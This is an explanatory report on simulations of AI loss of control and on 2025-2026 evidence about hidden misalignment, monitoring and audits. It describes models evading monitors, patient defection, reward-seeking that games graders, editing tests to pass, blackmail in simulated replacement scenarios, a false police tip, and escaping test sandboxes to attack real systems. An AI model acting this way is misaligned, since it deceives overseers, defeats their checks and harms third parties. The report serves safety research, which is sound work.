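Inheritance can also be hard to detect. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models to prefer owls and had each produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those numbers, had it produce more, and repeated the process for ten generations. The models chose or mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The average proportion retained from one generation to the next rose from 0.86 in the first half of the chain to 0.93 in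 the second.

When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still showed traces of the preference. So a trait can pass down through generations of models without showing up in a test run under slightly different conditions.

If self-propagation were between 0.86 and 0.93, EleutherAI's equations would give a plateau of about 14–18%, which is below 25% but still above the 10% line. The experiments are only a loose match for self-propagation in the model. A preference for owls does not promote its own spread, and two of the three lineages came from models picked because unusually many of their number sequences were usable for training. Self-propagation in the model also covers deliberate attempts to influence successors, which neither experiment tested.

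Misbehaviour can spread without training. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 AI agents working on mathematics problems, cheating spread through a shared library. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated and another 24% objected or reported it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. EleutherAI assumes that training matters more than deployment and ties turnover to the release of new models, so this kind of spread could happen much faster than its equations allow.

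In the companion post *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, David Johnston, who led the work at EleutherAI, says leakage and self-propagation are the least satisfactory parts of the model and puts little weight on its outputs as predictions. EleutherAI's introduction for general readers, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, gives top priority to finding out how leakage and self-propagation will change once uncooperative models no longer need human help to survive.

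## What an observer would see before control is lost

The uncooperative share rises gradually in most of EleutherAI's simulated futures, which should give developers time to notice. But developers can't see the share itself, only the part that their monitoring catches:

observed misbehaviour = true share × fraction detected

The observed rate of misbehaviour is the true share multiplied by the fraction that monitoring detects. At EleutherAI's central estimates for today, this is 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. If the true share doubled to 10% while detection fell to 25%, the observed rate would still be 2.5%. Better monitoring can also raise the observed rate when the true share is constant. If monitoring detected 80% of misbehaviour and the true share stayed at 5%, the observed rate would rise to 4%.

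### Why the signal usually gets through

The share of misbehaviour that developers detect doesn't halve easily in the simulation, because monitoring and evasion both build up over time. Evasion has to triple relative to monitoring for that share to fall from half to a quarter. Growth alone produces most of the evasion, so a little more uncooperative labour adds little at first. That labour also needs time to develop new ways around the monitors.

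The equations give these long-run detection rates for three levels of the true share:

| True uncooperative share | Fraction detected | Observed misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 43% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 34% | 8.4% |

While the true share grows fivefold, the observed rate more than triples. The signal is weaker than the danger, but it's still there.

At the central estimates, leakage alone can't push the share of uncooperative labour much past 5%. A bad outcome requires that labour to reproduce itself, which makes the share grow faster over time. EleutherAI predicts that observed misbehaviour will accelerate in the same way as AI takes over development from people, if safety policies don't change. It also expects researchers to find more misbehaviour passing between models or between sessions. If observed misbehaviour never accelerates, self-propagation may be weaker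 than assumed, or detection may be getting worse.

### A simple warning test

EleutherAI tested a simple rule on 900 simulated worlds with randomly chosen parameters. The rule is to check whether observed misbehaviour is above today's 2.5% when AI labour equals human labour.

Across all the worlds, 35% end well, meaning that the long-run uncooperative share is below 10%. The figure is 60% among worlds where the observed rate is at or below today's level and 29% among those where it is higher. The same check predicts the outcome better when AI labour is five times human labour, where the figures are 79% and 22%.

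These percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 worlds:

| When developers check | Observed rate compared with today | Worlds | End well | End badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | Same or lower | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| AI labour equals human labour | Higher | 80 | 23 | 57 |
| AI labour is five times human labour | Same or lower | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| AI labour is five times human labour | Higher | 77 | 17 | 60 |

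The first check is a poor alarm. It goes off in 80 of 100 worlds, including 23 of the 35 that end well, so an alarm raises the estimated chance of a bad outcome only from 65% to 71%. A low reading changes the estimate more, but low readings are rare.

Larger rises in observed misbehaviour are better evidence. By the time AI labour equals human labour, a third of the simulated worlds have observed misbehaviour rates more than a percentage point away from every good path. Developers in those worlds could tell they were in trouble, provided they trusted the simulation and could measure misbehaviour that precisely.

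If AI labour doubles every five months, waiting for the second check means waiting almost a year after the first. By then, the uncooperative share would already have passed 20% in the worlds that fail fastest.

### Paths that look alike

For every good path in its sample, EleutherAI found a bad path whose observed rate of misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. In an invented example, one world has a true misbehaviour rate of 6% and developers detect 60% of it, while another has a true rate of 18% and developers detect 20% of it. The observed rate is 3.6% in both.

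A good path can have a bad counterpart that looks the same to developers, but many bad paths have no good counterpart. Leaving false alarms aside, developers can't observe more misbehaviour than there is, so an observed rate of 20% means a true share of at least 20%. If the observed rate is 2%, the true share could still be far higher. Developers can therefore treat a bad record as a warning, but they can't treat a clean one as proof of safety, just as they can't trust a single model's clean test record if the model might recognise every test.

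A two-percentage-point margin is a loose standard for saying that two worlds look alike when today's rate is only 2.5%, because it would treat rates of 2.5% and 4.5% as the same. More precise measurement could separate some of these pairs, but not the two worlds in the example. To tell those apart, developers would need to know how much misbehaviour they were missing.

A fall in detected reward hacking may not mean that models are better aligned. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional company sees less reward hacking in its models, then discovers that much of the drop came from the behaviour becoming harder to detect. The company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9% and retrains its model. The results look good, but the company still can't rule out that the misalignment has again become harder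 to detect.

### Agent-4: a sudden jump and a smooth rise

In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can check, but it makes some effort to align its successor. Agent-4 is "adversarially misaligned". It has long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and it knows it must work against the developers to achieve them. It deliberately does poor work on some alignment research and plans to make the next system loyal to Agent-4.

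To reproduce this, EleutherAI raises leakage to 0.9 when Agent-4 arrives, far above its central estimate of 0.062. The uncooperative share of AI labour is already about 25% at the end of the Agent-3 period, when AI labour is ten times human labour. Almost all AI labour is uncooperative by the time it reaches 100 times human labour.

Such a jump causes a temporary rise in observed misbehaviour. Suppose that developers detect only 10% of misbehaviour and the true share suddenly rises from 25% to 80%, so the observed rate rises from 2.5% to 8%. Agent-4 then works to evade detection, and once the detection rate has fallen to 3%, the observed rate is back at 2.4%. Someone who compared only the first and last observed rates would see no problem.

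*AI 2027* also describes a visible warning, in which tools that read Agent-4's internal activations raise red flags when it thinks about deceiving the company. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, evidence against Agent-4 builds up for a month before alignment researchers circulate a memo about it. The warning is useful only if somebody can act on it in that time.

EleutherAI compares the jump with a smooth path on which leakage is about 0.47 from the start. On this path, the true share today would be close to 40%, but developers would detect only about 7% of misbehaviour, so the observed rate would still match today's 2.5%. Uncooperative labour would again take over almost completely by the time AI labour is 100 times human labour, but the observed rate would show no obvious sign of it.

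The smooth path has much worse detection as well as no jump, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. EleutherAI treats 30% as the lowest plausible detection rate today and offers the smooth path only as an illustration. The comparison therefore shows that a takeover could be almost silent if monitoring were extremely poor, but not that gradual takeovers are generally silent.

The hump also depends on the assumption that new uncooperative labour needs time to learn how to evade monitoring. A system that could already recognise tests and monitors when it arrived would need less time. In the example above, if monitors caught none of the additional misbehaviour from the first day onward, the observed rate would stay at 2.5%.

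### What recovery would take

In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain regains control. It returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, although this cuts AI's boost to its research from 70-fold to 20-fold. It also brings in five times as much human safety expertise and devotes most of its computing power to safety for three months. EleutherAI treats this as about ten times the previous safety effort and a tenfold slowdown in AI progress.

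According to the equations, developers would have to fix about 96% of misbehaviour to hold the uncooperative share at 10% if leakage is 0.9, compared with 38% if it is at the central estimate. EleutherAI finds that increasing both monitoring and the repair rate 30-fold would keep the share just above 10%.

The scenario slows progress tenfold, which gives developers ten times as long to monitor and repair for each unit of growth. If returns to safety spending diminish, so that ten times the spending yields about three times the output, the two changes together provide roughly the required 30-fold increase. EleutherAI doesn't put much weight on this match because it had to infer most of the numbers from a story. Its equations give a required increase of about 26-fold if leakage is 0.8 and 40-fold if it is 0.99.

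Even this only stops the situation from getting worse. OpenBrain recovers because it then makes a breakthrough in alignment, which would amount to a sharp fall in leakage. EleutherAI can't estimate what such a breakthrough would take, because past safety work shows only how quickly developers find and fix faults. It thinks leakage changes too little in its own equations and too much in *AI 2027*.

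How much the multiple depends on leakage matters more than its exact value. Developers who don't know how high leakage is could prepare for a threefold increase in monitoring, which is enough at the central estimate, and then need a thirtyfold increase. They could also slow down enormously when they didn't need to.

### Testing old models again

The paths that look alike differ in how much misbehaviour goes undetected, so EleutherAI proposes estimating that amount by preserving each model unchanged and retesting it whenever developers have a better audit. The preserved model can't learn new ways to evade detection, so its observed rate of misbehaviour should rise towards the true rate and then level off.

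Doing this for every model produces a matrix of rates. The figures here are invented:

| Model | 2026 audit | 2027 audit | 2028 audit | 2029 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 2027 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 2028 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 2029 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

If developers test only the newest model with the newest audit, they find 2.5% every year, so the trend looks flat. If they keep using the 2026 audit, misbehaviour seems to be disappearing, because they have been fixing the kinds that this audit can detect.

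Later audits of the older models, however, show that the true rate of misbehaviour has risen while detection has fallen. The rate for the 2026 model levels off near 5%, so the 2026 audit caught about half of its misbehaviour. The rate for the 2027 model has already reached 6.5% and is still rising, so the 2027 audit caught at most 38%.

A better estimate of the true rate would also improve EleutherAI's forecast, which is very sensitive to it.

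In the example, though, developers only find out in 2029 how much they missed in 2027, and AI labour that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold in two years. EleutherAI expects detection to be worst for the newest models on tasks they have only just become able to do, which is where a delay does the most harm. It suggests using older, better-understood systems for AI development, but that would be hard to sustain in a race unless every developer did the same.

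### What Anthropic's model cards show

EleutherAI finds some support for its proposal in the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. The reports include results from Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, simulates a situation for the model under test, and other models then judge the transcript. Because each report also scores some older models, EleutherAI could follow the same model from one report to the next, and it found that scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise.

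Three of the reports describe these audits:

| Report | Petri version | Auditors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 3.0 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3.0 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

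Anthropic's audit clearly changed between its reports on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. EleutherAI says the judges change with every report, but Anthropic (2026) lists the same version, auditors and judges for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. A rise between those two reports would therefore be poor evidence of better detection. The earlier of the two lists 346 scenarios and the later one 173, but because 346 is exactly twice 173, Anthropic may have counted each scenario once per auditor in the earlier report.

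The size of the rise is also uncertain. Anthropic shows the scores only as bar charts, so EleutherAI used two AI models to read the values off the charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores also combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly. Anthropic points out that a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

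Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour in question, a number that is largely arbitrary. A set with more of these scenarios would raise the scores even if the judges were no better at spotting misbehaviour.

Stricter judges could also raise the observed rate of uncooperative behaviour. A reader of *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* commented that a rising count means little unless researchers also track false alarms. Suppose that 5% of behaviour is uncooperative and an audit detects half of it. If the audit's false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3% of cooperative behaviour, the observed rate rises by almost two percentage points with no improvement in detection.

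A more realistic audit can detect less misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models' awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47%, but most models' rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed opportunities that had become less obvious. The effect of realism may also depend on the developer. According to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, reducing awareness of tests increases misaligned behaviour in Claude models, but in some other models lower awareness is associated with less concerning behaviour.

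The reports fit the prediction that newer audits find more, but they are weak evidence for it. Scoring the old transcripts with the new judges would be a cleaner test, because it would separate the effect of the judges from that of the scenarios. We also can't yet get a true rate for any model from the reports. In *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston found no sign that scores for older models were levelling off, though the series covers only Claude versions 4.5 to 4.8.

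### What would make the method fail

Even if the scores level off, the audits may have either found nearly everything or stopped improving. An audit that shares blind spots with earlier ones would produce the same plateau. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluations, because most of the evaluators come from the same model family as the system under test. Petri's judges come from three companies, which should reduce the problem.

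A model that recognises every reconstruction of its old work could also produce a false plateau. Anthropic reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies with 84% accuracy, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned being tested, but the institute's changes to make the tests more realistic barely reduced its ability to tell the difference when asked.

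Auditors need the original working conditions as well as the original model. EleutherAI recommends archiving models, audits and the context in which developers used them. The context is hard to archive for systems that search the web, because developers can't easily preserve the web as it was on a given day. Anthropic has made a small start by publishing a transcript that other researchers can study. It comes from a cybersecurity exercise in which a Claude model took offensive actions on the real internet while repeatedly stating that it believed it was in a simulation.

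Johnston doesn't expect any of these measurements to work once uncooperative systems are powerful. He would use them to keep a good situation from deteriorating. He proposes three zones: green, where risk is low; orange, where developers must respond; and red, where the readings may no longer be reliable. The orange zone has to be wide enough for developers to detect and correct a problem before they reach the red zone.

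The hardest case for this plan is what Johnston calls patient defection, in which a system behaves well almost all the time while it waits for a rare chance to gain power unseen. Seeing only 10% of misbehaviour would be tolerable if that 10% were representative, but it would include no patient defection.

Johnston gives several reasons for hope. If patient defectors could sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research, they would struggle to prevent a discovery that exposed them. If the defectors were spreading deliberately, cooperative researchers with far greater resources would probably find the method of spreading first. And if training simply produced more defectors over time, later audits would keep finding new misbehaviour in old models for longer, which would at least show that something was wrong.

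He considers these replies plausible but not conclusive. The last one works only if later audits catch the defectors. A system retired before it had a chance to defect would have left no misbehaviour in its records, so an auditor would have to offer it a convincing opportunity and hope it didn't recognise the test.

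## What measurements of real systems say about the assumed drivers

The simulations assume that hidden misalignment grows with capability and training, that competition makes it worse, that it can spread between systems, and that developers take time to find it. Evidence on each assumption appeared in 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from models that no company released, or from incidents that somebody happened to notice.

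### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated process called the grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

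Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish reward-seeking from following developers by changing what a model believes. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should be more honest than the second. If it seeks reward, the second copy should be more honest.

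The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried this on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
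|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the right-hand condition, broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so a developer who saw only that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The other condition shows that much of this honesty depended on what the model thought the grader wanted. Observed alignment improved while the model became less trustworthy, which is the pattern Canale's toy model assumes.

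The late version was already breaking the promise most of the time before it read any of the documents, and it broke it about as often afterwards (87%), so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless coding habits, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's supposed preference against those of users and OpenAI's leadership and against EU law, and also set these three against one another. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more often in every conflict that included it. Results for conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions probably weren't just better at learning from documents. The increase was uneven, though, and on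 two of the four main tests the evidence for it was mixed.

Two models that Redwood Research trained to cheat on coding tasks provide a useful check. Both learned to edit the tests meant to judge their work. On one coding habit, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b model to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

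The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't replicate. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their method working and warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup.

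For the simulations, this is a reason to doubt the constant leakage in EleutherAI's central estimate, though it doesn't measure leakage. Safety training might remove most of the reward-seeking before release, or it might teach the model what safety graders look for. Models that went through a full training process also show signs of the habit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

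### How a trait spreads during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) argues that researchers have mostly debated in words why training would make such a trait more common. To replace that debate with measurements, it introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find the one responsible and change it.

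*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation of this type, borrowed from population genetics. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. The behaviour of the Beam model at that stage partly predicted its later behaviour, but reinforcement learning could change how common a behaviour was dramatically. Predictions improved when they also used the behaviour's advantage under the grader. In each batch of training, a behaviour's weight grows on a logarithmic scale by

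κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training method, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how far above average those attempts score.

If a model has only two possible behaviours, and one always scores g standard deviations higher than the other, the equation raises the log-odds of the better-scoring behaviour by 2κη × g × π(1 − π) per batch. The factor π(1 − π) is tiny when the behaviour is rare, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. A behaviour that starts at 1% of attempts eventually reaches 50%, but halfway through that time it has reached only about 2%, so a developer who checked then would have little reason to worry. Almost nine tenths of the time passes before it reaches 10%.

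The same arithmetic makes rare misbehaviour hard to remove. In an idealised case where the grader consistently penalises a behaviour, reducing its rate from 1% to 0.1% takes more than eight times as long as reducing it from 50% to 1%. Developers can speed up the removal by building tasks that provoke the behaviour, but only if they know about it.

Clymer's simulated agents drifted quickly at first and then more and more slowly. By contrast, a trait with a steady advantage in training spreads slowly at first and then faster, so past stability would be poor evidence that it will stay rare.

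Reward-seeking may have an advantage over narrower tricks because asking what the grader wants helps on almost every task, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only on that kind of test. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. The variety needed for this, plotted against reward-seeking's starting frequency on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency multiplies the required variety by a roughly constant factor.

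If that is right, the variety that makes a model generally capable would also make it more likely to seek reward, which gives some support to the assumption that hidden misalignment rises with capability. The o3 experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because it follows one run over time instead of comparing runs with different amounts of variety.

### Scores that fell as models improved

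Other measurements point the opposite way. The misalignment scores in Anthropic's reports, which EleutherAI used to estimate the repair rate, fell while Claude models became much more capable. OpenAI's monitors detected less deception in GPT-5.2 Thinking than in o3. Most of Canale's measured exponents suggest that scaling helps with visible risks.

So more capable models don't necessarily misbehave more visibly, at least while developers are working to remove the misbehaviour. This is consistent with the o3 result, which comes from training without safety measures and shows what reinforcement learning can do by itself. The other results show what a monitor or audit can still find after developers have intervened.

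The blackmail tests show that a score can improve while the problem takes new forms. In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The model attempted blackmail or other misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. In one, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair it had learned about from emails.

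Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But follow-up work on its Alignment Science Blog describes new scenarios in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. These failures may be less serious than blackmail, and because researchers built the scenarios to find failures, the results don't show how common such behaviour is. They do show that a near-perfect score on last year's test doesn't rule out many other kinds of misbehaviour.

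The automated auditors behind such scores also have weaknesses. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one AI model to investigate others for planted behaviours. Under their first two scoring rules, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and including models with no planted behaviours. The resulting auditor, based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the stronger Opus 4.6.

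If an auditor's tendency to exaggerate or miss things changes from year to year, the trend in scores will be wrong. This is another reason to run each new audit on preserved older models, as EleutherAI proposes.

### What competition does to models

The best-known experiment on competition concerns models that compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful, and also less honest:

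| Competition | Gain in success | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting point. A rise of 188.6% would bring the share of social media posts containing disinformation to about 2.9% if it was 1% before training, and to about 58% if it was 20%.

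The changes appeared even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The messages the audience preferred were more often deceptive, so nobody needed to reward deception directly. The same mechanism operates when a grader can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Here, customers or voters act as the grader.

The result matters for AI companies because they too want users to like their models and come back. If they train on what users prefer, competition could add new faults to each generation, which would raise N in the ledger. But companies also run other tests, see complaints and have a reputation to protect, all of which the simulation leaves out. A company that sells to hospitals or banks might gain customers by being more careful than its rivals.

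### What competition does to laboratories

The race models make a different assumption, that a company tests less when its rivals are close. Training a model to sell products can't show whether this is true. That would require records of how long each company tested each model, how many people worked on the tests and how close the nearest rival was. Even a clear fall in testing time might not mean less testing, because automated audits can now finish in hours work that used to take people weeks.

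The indirect evidence from mid-2026 doesn't all point towards less testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs, in which it found three incidents of its own. Race games in which companies only choose a speed or a safety level don't capture how one company's disclosure can lead its closest competitor to look harder for hidden problems.

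On speed, the companies behaved more like the competitors in the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards. An outsider can't tell whether a company continues because its systems are safe or because stopping would let a rival catch up, and the company itself may not be sure.

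These few events at two companies aren't enough to estimate how strongly competition reduces testing, which the race models need as an input.

### Misalignment that begins after release

In EleutherAI's equations, uncooperative behaviour passes mainly from one generation of models to the next. Redwood Research argues that this behaviour could also spread among copies of a single model within days, after the model has passed its tests without deception.

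The argument begins with the possibility that a model pursues dangerous goals only when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task in the real world, with more computing power and freedom than any test provides. Most copies would never get such a task. But a copy that did might influence others through notes in shared code, internet posts that other copies read, or altered memory files and instructions. A more capable copy might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and use it to tamper with the servers that run all the other copies.

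A model with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others, because they would help it achieve the goal. It would not have needed to deceive its testers, since it didn't have the goal when they tested it. Redwood Research therefore expects this route to become possible at lower levels of capability than deliberate deception during training.

The number of affected copies depends heavily on the rate of spread, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one use in a million triggers the problem. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but a billion uses would trigger it about 1,000 times. If each affected copy influences half a copy on average, the spread soon dies out after affecting about 2,000 copies in all. If each influences 1.1 others on average, the number keeps growing until something stops it, yet the tests before release would look the same in both cases.

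The main real example so far is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on Twitter/X. Redwood Research thinks the trait spread through what the model read on the internet. The case is good evidence that a strange trait can take hold after release, but the behaviour was public and obvious. In the DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, cheating also spread through a shared library, and some of the agents reported it. Neither case involved a model hiding a long-term goal.

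A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a bad influence should disappear when the conversation ends. This is less reassuring when agents share files and keep memories. A better reason for confidence, given in Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos model, is that the model isn't good enough at careful long-term planning to spread misalignment without someone noticing quickly. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects this to change soon.

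A company could also point out that its earlier models never tried anything like this. Redwood Research considers this argument reasonable only if the new model and its working conditions resemble the old ones, and each increase in capability makes that less likely. The company also might not catch a few clumsy attempts first, because a model may not try until it has a good opportunity to succeed.

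Redwood Research checked whether companies' reports on particular models considered that misalignment could spread during deployment. Anthropic's report on Mythos analysed this possibility, although its overall risk assessment didn't refer to that analysis. The reports on Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark didn't discuss it. These findings are weak evidence about how likely such spread is, but they suggest that current safety assessments mostly assume a model will keep behaving as it did when it was first deployed.

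### Seventy-two days to find a false tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

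The model had been generating example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and never sent it to investigators, so the harm was small. Nobody at the department knew about it until Anthropic called.

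Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in one of four categories. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

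In the models, delay matters because capability keeps growing while a fault goes unnoticed. If AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI assumes, it grows by nearly 40% in 72 days. The 72 days cover only the time to discovery, and changing the training and checking that the change worked would add to the delay.

One case isn't enough to estimate a typical delay. The average from a larger collection of incidents would probably be too short, because the collection could include only faults that somebody has found and would miss those that have stayed hidden longest.

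The more serious incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, were also discovered by searching old records. After the first review found three cases, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this scan found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

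A mistaken belief explains only part of this. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. But Anthropic found that the models always stayed within the exercise they were given and never coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

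No deliberate evasion kept these incidents hidden, so EleutherAI's evasion term does not explain why they were missed. The evidence was in the transcripts, but it went unnoticed because there were hundreds of millions of them. Monitoring that keeps pace with the volume of work could catch such cases, but catching a system that concealed its actions would also require better detection.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The delay for this kind of fault should therefore fall from weeks to moments. The classifier might not catch a false tip submitted through an ordinary web form, which is a different kind of fault.

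### OpenAI slows down

In most of these models, developers keep the same pace whatever happens. But in August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

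OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If a racing company in Gan's model monitored all its capability research this way within the same research budget, the monitoring would use about 8% of the company's computing power, more than the 5% that goes to safety research. OpenAI uses the system only for the riskiest work.

Under the new rules, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test, Fortune (2026) reports. A false alarm can therefore stop expensive work, which is a significant concession for a company in a race.

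In Gan's equations, a complete two-week delay at racing speed would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74% if all three companies took it, and by about a third of a percentage point if only one did. How a company uses the time could matter much more. In the ledger's race example, the stock of hidden faults reaches 28 after five generations. If a scare after the third generation led the developer to restore the original testing and repair rates, the stock would be about 17 after the fifth, even with the number of new faults still growing by 20% a generation.

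How much a response like this reduces the risk depends on whether companies keep the new safeguards after the scare has passed. A few months of evidence from one company isn't enough to tell whether they will.

OpenAI's response does not address faults that produce no incident. The company slowed down after its models had broken into another company, and its new monitors can flag only activity they recognise. Fortune notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.
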